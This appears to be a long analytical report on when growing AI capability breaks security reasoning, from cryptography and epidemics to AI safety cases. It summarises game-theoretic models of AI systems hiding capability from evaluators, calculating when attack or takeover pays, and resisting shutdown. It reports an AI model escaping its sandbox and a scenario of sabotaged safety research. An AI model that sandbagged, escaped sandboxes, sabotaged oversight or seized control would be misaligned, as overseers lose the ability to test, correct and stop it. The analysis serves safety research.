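# When greater AI capability changes a security problem in kind and not only in degree

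## What separates a change in kind from a change in degree

People who protect a computer network, a laboratory or a country against intelligent opponents can rarely prove that they are safe, so they infer it from what they know. For example, a bank may conclude from the length of its encryption keys that no thief can read its records, and an artificial intelligence (AI) company may conclude from a model's behavior in testing that the public can use it. A security inference is a step from something defenders know to the conclusion that they are safe enough. It depends on premises about the opponent, many of which concern capability, meaning what an agent can bring about if it tries, given its skills, tools and resources.

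This report considers three kinds of opponent: AI systems themselves, people who attack with AI's help, and states that compete to build the most advanced systems. All are strategic agents, meaning that they choose their actions based on how others will respond. When such an opponent grows more capable, the defenders' argument that they are safe may still hold with new numbers. This is a change in degree, and defenders can compensate by buying more of the protection they already have at a bearable cost. If the greater capability instead makes a premise of the argument false, and no affordable adjustment of the numbers restores the conclusion, the change is one in kind, or a regime change. Buying more of the same protection then wastes money, and defenders need a different argument for being safe.

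The working test is to write out the inference and its premises, then ask whether greater capability has made a premise false or only changed a number. Cryptography is a good place to apply it because one can calculate how much computation attack and defence each require.

### Longer keys and Shor's algorithm

A symmetric cipher scrambles and unscrambles a message with one secret key, a string of n bits. An attacker with no better method can try the keys one by one, which takes up to 2ⁿ trials, and half that on average. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated the time and money this search would take with the hardware of the day. A programmable chip on a $400 card could find a 40-bit key in about five hours. Finding a 56-bit key for DES, then the US government's standard cipher for sensitive unclassified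 data, would take an average of 19 days with $300,000 worth of such chips, and 12 seconds for an intelligence agency willing to spend $300 million.

Defenders can offset a faster attacker by using a longer key. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work, while encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. If an attacker becomes a million times faster, 20 more bits cancel the gain, because a million is about 2²⁰. Blaze and colleagues applied the same reasoning to future attackers. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it doubles a little over 13 times in twenty years, so they added about 14 bits to the 75 they thought adequate at the time and recommended 90. Two decades of exponential growth in the attacker's capability therefore amounted to a small change in degree.

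All of this assumes that the attacker has no shortcut. Blaze and colleagues made that assumption explicitly and added that cryptographers consider it rash, because inspecting a cipher can't definitively show whether a shortcut exists.

Public-key systems, a different family of ciphers, let strangers agree on a secret key or sign documents. The best known, RSA, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, that a quantum computer could do this efficiently. His method uses a repeating pattern in remainders. When the powers of 7 are divided by 15, for example, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², or 49, and the numbers on either side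 of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For numbers hundreds of digits long, there is no known fast way to find the period on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can work on a superposition of all the exponents together and use interference, through an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, to reveal the period.

The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of digits, meaning it grows only as a fixed power of the key's length. For the algorithm in its plainest form, that power is roughly a cube. To offset an attacker who is a million times faster, the owner of a 2,048-bit RSA key would need a key 100 times longer, because 100³ is a million. With ordinary arithmetic, the owner's own decryption also grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so it would take about a million times as much work too. Against key search, adding 20 bits to the key gave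 the same protection.

Shor's algorithm, on a machine able to run it, falsifies the premise that lengthening a key adds vastly more work for the attacker than for the owner. The inference depends on this premise, not on the absence of shortcuts. As Blaze and colleagues noted, every public-key system known in 1996 was already open to shortcuts of some sort. Those shortcuts left the premise true, so users could compensate by making keys ten or more times longer.

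Defenders can still recover by replacing the system. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, built on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. *PQC for Engineers* (2023), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, warns that this change is unlike earlier cipher upgrades because no drop-in replacement is possible. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use. The cost is bearable, at 2.5 to 5 percent of a year's IT budget spread over several years, according to one consultant's estimate in The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* (2026). The new systems rely on a different assumption, that certain other mathematical problems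 are hard, and no amount of spending on longer RSA keys would provide that.

The new premise could fail as well. *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the case for the public-key systems in use rests on the lack of known attacks. People keep looking for attacks, and in November 2026 Anthropic published one, found with AI, that lowered the company's long-term confidence in two of the new standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees no real threat to either standard, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

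### Smooth growth, sharp outcomes and valid inferences

Disputes about AI often conflate whether capability grows smoothly, whether the outcome changes sharply, and whether the inference stays valid. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, as an epidemic shows.

R₀ is the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone else is still susceptible. If R₀ is below 1, every chain of infection eventually dies out. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the mean size of an outbreak as 1/(1 − R₀), which is 2 cases at an R₀ of 0.5 and 10 cases at 0.9. If the virus adapts a little more and R₀ rises to 1.1, the chain started by a single case still has a 1/R₀ chance, or ten in eleven, of dying out early, by another formula in the same paper. Otherwise, the outbreak spreads until it runs short of people to infect, and in the simplest textbook model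 it reaches about 18 percent of the population. In a city of a million, a shift from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore replaces an average of ten cases with a one-in-eleven chance of about 176,000.

R₀ passed a threshold, a value at which the outcome switches, without any abrupt change in the virus. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* states that, in the standard approximation, a giant outbreak has a positive probability if and only if R₀ exceeds 1.

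Even just above the threshold, one infected person is unlikely to start a large outbreak. *Near-critical SIR epidemic on a random graph with given degrees* explains that the probability is of the order of R₀ − 1. In its example of a million people and an R₀ of about 1.01, the outbreak will very probably stay contained if the first patients have fewer than ten or so contacts whom they might infect, and a large epidemic will very probably follow if they have far more than a hundred. A town just above the threshold could therefore have the virus introduced several times without a large outbreak, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that the town is still below the threshold.

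A health officer might reason that the next introduction of a disease will die out after a handful of cases because earlier ones did. As R₀ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the officer needs more beds, which is a change in degree. Above 1, the premise that every chain of transmission dies out is false, and a ward sized for past outbreaks is no help in a large one. A colleague who had measured R₀ and inferred safety only while it stayed below 1 would face the same sharp change in outcome, but would not have relied on a premise that the change made false.

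A sudden leap in capability can still be a change only in degree. If key search suddenly became a million times faster, defenders could still rely on longer keys, given 20 more bits and time to install them. Quantum factoring could change the problem in kind even though the machine it requires is becoming easier to build step by step. Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) cut the estimated number of quantum bits, or qubits, needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key from 20 million to under a million. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days for a type of hardware that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. (That estimate assumes the suppressed kind of error never happens, and rises to 45,000 qubits if each qubit has one such error in about an hour. The two papers assume different machines, so their figures are not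 directly comparable.) None of these reductions makes any RSA key in use less safe until somebody owns a machine that meets the requirement. Estimates of when that will be run from 2030 to more than 30 years away, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Gidney writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow," and favours retiring the vulnerable systems on NIST's proposed schedule anyway.

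In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) argues that AI capabilities have grown continuously, if exponentially. He cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of tasks AI systems can complete roughly quadruples every year. Even if this is true, it settles only the question of how capabilities grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, replied that continuous movement from one situation to another does not remove the need to generalise between them. Barak responded that continuous growth also provides intermediate failures to learn from, which is a further claim about what people can learn from weaker systems.

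Smooth growth helps defenders if it gives them time, and how much time depends on the rate. Moody and colleagues allow at least ten years for replacing a cipher, and in ten years anything that quadruples annually grows about a millionfold.

### Which inference, and whose

Whether an advance counts as a change in kind depends on which inference one has in mind. Chen and colleagues list the effects of a large quantum computer on common algorithms. RSA and systems based on elliptic curves would be "No longer secure", while the same machine would leave AES, the symmetric cipher that succeeded DES, with "Larger key sizes needed". AES has no known regularity like the repeating remainders for a quantum computer to exploit, so the attacker falls back on Grover's algorithm, a general quantum search method that gets through 2ⁿ keys in about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. Doubling the key length restores the old margin,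 and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no quantum method can speed up such a search exponentially.

Chen and colleagues also observe that the usual measure of a cipher's strength, "bits of security", could not guide the move to new systems. It measures the work an ordinary computer would need to break an algorithm, so defenders who relied on it alone would have seen nothing wrong with RSA.

A decade later, even the advice about AES looks overcautious. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda calculates that breaking AES with a 128-bit key by Grover's method would take about 4 × 10²³ times the computing resources needed to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key by Shor's. NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve systems after 2030 and prohibit them after 2035, but to keep symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security approved (Regenscheid, 2026).

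Whether a change is one of kind also depends on the defender. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a machine exists that can read it. Moody and colleagues give this practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", as a main reason for urgency. Suppose a hospital must keep records private for forty years. If a suitable quantum computer arrives within that time, the hospital's inference from the strength of RSA is already unsound for any records an adversary has copied. A shop that encrypts a payment code valid for ten minutes has no such problem until the machine is running. The cost of changing ciphers also varies between defenders, which matters because the definition includes the word "affordable". Some defenders need only a software update, while others would have to upgrade or redesign cryptographic hardware and may not be able to afford it.

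Policy proposals sometimes skip this step and sort the capabilities themselves into new and familiar. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier urges lawmakers to focus on AI capabilities that let attackers do what was "previously impossible or impractical", and to leave intensified versions of old problems, such as more convincing faked videos, to existing law with modest changes. But making an impractical attack practical can easily be a change of degree. Frazier concedes that reasonable people might disagree about privacy, where AI systems can infer a pregnancy from purchases or depression from patterns of language. Much of that disagreement goes away once somebody states the reasoning being relied on. People can no longer assume that a company doesn't know something because they haven't told it. They can still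 expect companies to guard their files because a regulator can fine them for leaks, though the fines may need to be larger.

The same goes for the idea of one decisive threshold for AI as a whole. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that general intelligence is the wrong thing to watch, and that the danger to humanity begins with agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world, which includes predicting people, building coalitions, acquiring resources and planning over years. A system could reach that level while still being very bad at tasks it can pay others to do. Commenters objected that this threshold moves, because humans with AI tools are stronger opponents than humans without them. The author agrees but doubts that this will protect humanity, since AI systems could adopt many of the same aids. Both sides treat the threshold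 as depending on how capable the AI is relative to its opponents, which seems right. If so, there is little reason to expect everything to change on a single date. Different inferences can fail at different times for different defenders, and some may never fail.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known claim that AI capability will produce a change in kind comes from *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter cars crash less and smarter drones kill fewer bystanders. Developers conclude that smarter systems are safer, test a far more capable one in a closed environment, find that it behaves very well and release it. If the system is poorly aligned, meaning that its aims differ from those of the people it should serve, cooperation is still its best policy while it is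 weak, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer benefits from cooperating and acts on its own aims. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In one variant, the system has no early plan to deceive. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it does useful work for years until it becomes able to wire electrodes into the sponsor's brain. In these stories, capability can grow smoothly and everything the developers observe can be accurate. Their mistake is to assume that a system's behaviour under human control shows how it will behave without that control. Bostrom offers a scenario without measurements, and the deceptive version requires an AI that has its own aims, foresees how people will react and can hide what it wants. Experiments are needed to find out how far real systems meet those conditions.

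Defenders lean on other inferences besides the one from good behaviour. Where the opponent is an AI system, a person with AI's help or a rival state, these carry most of the weight:

- The system is unable to do the harm, so it needs no further restraint.
- An attack would cost more than it could be expected to gain, so nobody will attempt one.
- The system behaved well in tests, so it will behave well in use.
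- Weaker systems will fail first and on a small scale, so developers will have learned to handle stronger ones by the time they arrive.
- Training produced the behaviour that developers wanted, so the behaviour will last as the system grows more capable.
- Capable AI systems will depend on things that humans can withhold, so humans will keep bargaining power over them.
- Defenders can find and repair flaws in software about as fast as attackers can exploit them, so networks will stay usable.
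- A state that tried to seize a decisive lead in AI would provoke its rivals into stopping it, so no state will try.

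## Safety arguments that rest on what a system cannot do

The simplest reason to leave an AI system unguarded is that it cannot do the harm in question. If a chatbot cannot hack into a power station, nobody needs to find out whether it would try to, or whether a user would ask it to. This is useful because aims are hard to measure.

To make this argument, a developer names a harm, works out which abilities it would take, and tests whether the model has them. Tests miss things, so the developer sets a warning threshold some way below the point where the harm becomes possible. A model that scores below the threshold counts as safe, even without safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that it expected to lose that assurance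 soon.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. For each, it describes how the harm could come about and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with 2021 tools. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, and Critical if it finds and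 exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

The inability argument already fails at the capability level OpenAI calls High, from which point its rules forbid releasing a model without safeguards. OpenAI describes High capabilities as adding to existing risks and Critical ones as bringing a "qualitatively new threat vector", which sounds like the difference between degree and kind. At Critical, the company also stops assuming that an unreleased model can do no severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development.

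Other developers have adopted similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the policies it compares all include tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities, as well as conditions for halting development if the developer's protections fall short.

A model that breaks into a hardened test network has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model didn't manage it with the instructions, tools and time it was given. OpenAI tries to reduce this uncertainty by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The conclusion therefore depends on the margin between the measured capability and the level that would be dangerous. If the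 length of the tasks that AI systems can complete keeps quadrupling every year, a fourfold margin lasts one year for new models. It could also shrink for an old model if users find better ways to run it.

### What has to replace inability

Once a model has the ability, a wider margin does not help, and the developer needs a different reason to believe that nobody will come to harm. OpenAI lists the claims it might rely on. Against malicious users, it could show that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands attempts to bypass its refusals, that monitors catch misuse before it does too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a model that might do harm on its own, it could show that the model has good values or reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems can detect and stop it, or that it has no channel through which to act.

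The last of these is an inability argument on a smaller scale. By this reasoning, a model that is good at attacking networks is harmless if it can't reach one. But greater capability can make that premise false as well. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration mistake in the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, to get past its network isolation and gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

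As long as no model can help a novice make a weapon, the public doesn't depend on any company's safeguards to prevent it. Once models can, the public does depend on those safeguards, and each developer's cover only its own models. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

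### When a developer cannot tell

Test results don't always show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that recent internal tests of Astra, a model still in development, showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in writing software on its own. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. The assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused all work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. By that December, it was assuming that new models could pose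 a High risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg news item.

Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) could still say only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI released the model on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

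An inability argument requires the developer to show that the model can't cause the harm in question. The argument fails as soon as nobody can show this, which may be well before anyone demonstrates that the model can cause it. Treating a model as dangerous when its abilities are in doubt makes sense if missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm.

False alarms can cost money and delay research, though. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI acted partly because of Astra and partly because its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. New monitors, meant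 to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, added an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity they covered. The company said the tighter security also caused significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI could evidently bear all this, but it's less clear that a small developer could.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other fields have long had to argue that a machine is safe without being able to say it is too weak to hurt anyone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note its history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case can still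 rest partly on what the system cannot do. Under a threshold rule, a developer may proceed by default until a test indicates danger, whereas a developer who needs a safety case may not proceed until the argument is good enough.

Some developers had already accepted this for particular dangers. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes a requirement to write "an affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

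OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. A sound case for one model may therefore not carry over to the next, more capable one. The guidelines also cover only frontier reinforcement learning runs, not internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

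OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November 18 it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. It was also holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work. OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the sandboxes. A model needs wider access once staff and customers use it, so safety then depends more on its alignment and on controls built into the products.

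OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards so that a failure in one needn't be a disaster. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all four fail together one time in ten thousand. If a single skill, such as finding flaws in software, defeats all four, the chance that they fail together is closer to one in ten. A more capable model is more likely to have such a skill, so the case for any set of layers needs checking again whenever capability grows.

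### Why a capable system might hide its ability

So far, a test result has been a measurement that the tested system does not choose, but a strategic agent may be able to choose its result. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a paper mostly about bargaining between humans and AI, works out when an agent would do this.

In Mohseni's game, an AI system is either highly capable or weak and, independently, either aligned or misaligned. Humans see the result of an evaluation and then halt the system or let it continue. A weak system can only look weak. A highly capable one can show its ability or hide it at some loss to itself, and evaluators detect the hiding with probability η. Humans gain if they let a weak system or a capable, aligned one continue, and lose if they let a capable, misaligned one continue. Everyone gets zero if humans halt the system,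 and the system gets a value V if it continues.

Suppose humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, because the expected loss from the misaligned ones outweighs the gain from the rest. A system that shows its ability then gets nothing, while one that hides it gets a benefit V if it escapes detection, which has probability 1 − η. If hiding loses the system an amount C whether or not it is caught, it benefits on average from hiding whenever C is less than (1 − η)V. With V at 10 and C at 2, an evaluation that catches half the hiders still leaves them an expected gain of 3. The evaluation has to catch 80 percent to remove the incentive, because the expected benefit of hiding then falls to 2, which equals C.

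Humans can work this out too, and they may still let the hiders through. Suppose they gain 1 from each weak system and lose 1 on average from each highly capable one, and that 40 percent of systems are highly capable and all of those hide it. If evaluators catch half the hiders, 80 percent of all systems look weak, of which a quarter are highly capable. Averaged over all systems, continuing with every system that looks weak gains humans 0.6 from the weak ones and loses 0.2 from the hiders, which is better than halting everything.

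Mohseni's Proposition 6 gives the general result. If highly capable systems are not too common and give up less than (1 − η)V by hiding their capability, they all hide it in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a stable outcome in which each side responds as well as it can to the other and nobody acts at random. In the example, "not too common" means up to two thirds of all systems. Above that share, no such equilibrium exists. Humans would halt even the systems that look weak, so capable systems would gain nothing by hiding and would stop hiding. Humans could then trust systems that look weak, which would make hiding worthwhile again.

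In this game, aligned and misaligned systems both hide because they value continuing and expect humans to halt them. Both types always hide, and evaluators catch both at the same rate, so catching a system hiding does not change the odds that it is misaligned. Mohseni also allows an aligned system to value the good it does for humans, which gives it an extra reason to hide. If that good is worth 2 to the system, it hides until the detection rate reaches about 83 percent. At detection rates between 80 and 83 percent, only aligned systems would hide.

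The result requires a system that values continuing, foresees the halt and can fake weakness convincingly. Researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, which shows that faking weakness is possible but is little evidence of whether a model would do it for its own reasons.

The assumption most open to dispute is that aligned and misaligned systems lose the same amount by hiding. "Aligned" here means only that a system gives weight to human welfare. A system that was also deeply averse to deceiving people would lose much more by hiding. If it lost enough, it would never hide, and concealment would then be strong evidence of misalignment. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI is training its models to be more honest about their capabilities and limitations. If that works, tests would be more reliable and a caught deception would be more informative.

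The condition that highly capable systems are uncommon is also doubtful at the frontier. A company that has just finished its largest training run has good reason to expect a highly capable model, regardless of the test results.

Since 2025, OpenAI has tracked sandbagging, in which a model conceals its capabilities. Under its framework, OpenAI could respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the concealment, or by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. An upper bound could still support the inability argument, but only if someone can justify it without relying on the model's own performance.

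### Rules triggered by capability

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI have to decide what should trigger a rule. In The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier proposes focusing on qualitative leaps in capability and attaching controls to particular abilities. For example, he would require supervised access to systems that can design biological agents and adversarial testing of systems that operate on their own. Small firms that make "boring AI", such as appointment schedulers and tutoring programs, would avoid the cost of new rules. Frazier also observes that these leaps change whom defenders have to watch. It is somewhat feasible to monitor a state's access to certain chemicals, but impossible to monitor everyone's. OpenAI also wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on capability.

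A strong advantage of this approach is that it puts the effort where the inability argument has failed. Its weakness is that the trigger depends on test results. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because that gives every capable system a reason to hide what it can do. The company that built the system has a similar reason to test it less rigorously if a high score would stop a profitable product, so outside testing matters even if the model conceals nothing.

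Some laws, including a California law and the EU's AI Act, avoid the problem by deciding which models they cover partly on something a model can't disguise, the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles models covered by these two laws. However, the amount of computing is only a rough guide to a model's ability. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less additional training than before.

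Another answer is to give systems more reason to be honest. Suppose developers halt only half of the systems that show high capability and let the other half continue under strong safeguards, while still halting every system they catch hiding. With V at 10, showing its ability is worth 5 to a system on average. Hiding, which subtracts 2, is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 30 percent. Under the stricter rule, it was the better choice whenever that chance was below 80 percent. Astra's history is closer to this version of the game than to Mohseni's. OpenAI judged the model to be at the Critical level, strengthened its protections and released it within four weeks of raising the alarm. A capable system has less to gain from hiding under such a rule, but humans are safer only if the safeguards work on the systems that developers let continue.

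## When an attack becomes worth attempting

A developer who lets a dangerous system run needs some reason to expect that it won't use its abilities against people. One possible reason is that the system would do better by not attacking. A bank teller could walk out with the cash, but the bank would probably catch the thief, and the job is worth more than the cash. This reasoning applies even to a dishonest teller, so it is attractive for AI systems whose aims nobody can read directly. But it assumes that an attempt is likely to fail. As an agent grows more capable, its chance of success rises, and at some point attacking can become the better choice even though the agent's goals have not changed.

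### The chance of success at which attacking pays

Suppose that a successful attack is worth B to an agent, a failed one costs it C, and complying is worth s. If the attack succeeds with probability q, it is worth qB − (1 − q)C on average. This is more than s when

q > (s + C)/(B + C).

With invented values of 100 for B, 20 for C and 10 for s, the threshold is 30/120, or 25 percent. An agent with a 2 percent chance of success and one with a 24 percent chance both comply. They could have the same long record of good conduct, and no one could tell from it how close the second was to attacking. If the second agent's chance rose to 26 percent, it would attack. This threshold explains the switch from compliance to attack that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

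The chance of success an agent needs before it attacks depends heavily on what it gets by behaving well. If complying is worth 70, the agent attacks only when its chance of success is above 75 percent. If humans are about to replace it and complying is worth nothing, that threshold falls to 17 percent.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers misaligned AI systems that expect stronger successors to make them obsolete and have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its opening story, set in 2028, one such model finds security holes in its own data centre but leaves them alone because it has no plan for using them that justifies the risk of discovery. It limits itself to subtle sabotage, mostly of safety research that humans find hard to check. Nine months later the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, which leads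 to a takeover. The weaker model's restraint fits the formula. A 1 percent chance of winning a prize of 100 is worth only 1 on average, so a penalty slightly above 1 deters even an agent that gets nothing from complying.

Defenders can respond to a rising chance of success by making failure more costly. With B at 100 and s at 10, these are the smallest penalties that still deter:

| Chance of success | Penalty needed |
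|---|---|
| 25% | 20 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 75% | 260 |
| 90% | 800 |
| 99% | 8,900 |

As an attack becomes more likely to succeed, the change is at first one of degree, since a larger penalty can still make the attack not worth attempting. But the required penalty grows without limit as success approaches certainty, and humans can take from an AI system only things that it values and they control. Once the required penalty exceeds the largest one they can threaten, the premise that attacks don't pay is false, and the change is one in kind. Penalties can deter an agent at any odds of success only if it values complying at least as much as a successful attack.

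Redwood Research suggests raising the value of complying instead. Developers would donate money to a foundation that represents a misaligned system's interests, and in return the system would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and help make later models safe. Such offers get more expensive as the system's prospects improve, which is a good reason to make deals early. With the invented values, an agent with an even chance of success would need to get 40 from complying, and one with a 90 percent chance would need 88. An agent that doubts humans will pay needs a larger promise still, although a very large one may seem less credible.

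The formula compares attacking now with complying for good, but an agent that expects to grow stronger can also wait. Suppose its chance of success is 30 percent this year and will be 60 percent next year. Attacking now is worth 16 on average, which is more than the 10 from complying, but attacking next year would be worth 52. Even if the agent gets nothing in the meantime, waiting is better if it has more than a 31 percent chance of not being replaced during the year. It may therefore stay peaceful well after its chance of success passes the threshold. If developers replace models quickly, a model in this position has to act sooner, with worse odds.

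### How much power is worth

We have assumed so far that success is worth much more to the agent than compliance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far this holds when nobody knows the agent's goals. In the simplest of his definitions, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and others too. An agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, can never do worse with these extra options. Absolute power is the limiting case, in which the agent can bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, such an agent would never prefer another position to absolute power, and it would find near-absolute power almost as attractive.

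Most real choices involve trade-offs, and then power may not predict what an agent will do. Tarsney gives an example with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of one half, leaving the others at one in six each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and the fourth worthless prefers the first option, because it gets a perfect outcome for certain instead of five times in six. An agent that cares for only one of the four prefers the second option, which produces that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't say which option it will choose.

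Tarsney concludes that the general usefulness of power supports few conclusions about agents in a world like the present one, where even the strongest cannot hope for absolute power and seeking it is very risky. It supports more conclusions about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Greater capability therefore makes an attack more likely to succeed, and it can also make power attractive to agents with a much wider range of goals. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have serious consequences, which is the case the threshold describes.

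### Patience and the risk of shutdown

The value of compliance and control also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that earns one unit of reward in each period while it runs. Humans shut it down with probability p in each period. The agent values a reward one period later at a fraction γ of the same reward now, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. Always complying is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The agent can instead seize control, which ends the risk of shutdown and is worth γ/(1 − γ) minus a one-time loss.

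With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a shutdown risk p of 1 percent, complying is worth 50.25 to the agent and control is worth 99, so the agent seizes control if the penalty for doing so is less than 48.75. With γ at 0.9 and p at 10 percent, the penalty would have to be less than about 3.74. If there is no penalty, the agent seizes control whenever γ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 when p is 1 percent.

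Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the agent switches to attacking at a certain level of patience. Suppose instead that a takeover can fail, and that failure means shutdown. If an attempt has no other downside, the agent with a γ of 0.99 needs a chance of success above 50.25/99, or about 51 percent. If humans reduce the risk of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per period, complying is worth about 91 and the agent needs about a 92 percent chance. The threat of shutdown that humans rely on to control a system can therefore also give it a reason to attack.

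Saklakov then lets humans respond. If the agent would lose nothing by fighting and both sides know this, humans do better to shut it down first, so no peaceful arrangement is stable. If the agent would lose by fighting, peace can last. This result also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If the chance of success were 5 percent, even the patient agent would expect about 5 from fighting and 50 from complying, so peace would be possible. Growing capability could end that peace even if the agent's patience and goals stayed the same.

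Saklakov draws on mathematical results about reinforcement learning to argue more broadly that almost any misaligned agent would want to remove the risk of shutdown. Tarsney considers such results valuable but limited, because they assume fairly specific things about an agent's goals (for example, that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time) and about the situations it faces. Saklakov's agent also attacks immediately or never, because its odds do not improve with time, whereas a system that waits to attack must expect its odds to improve.

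### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

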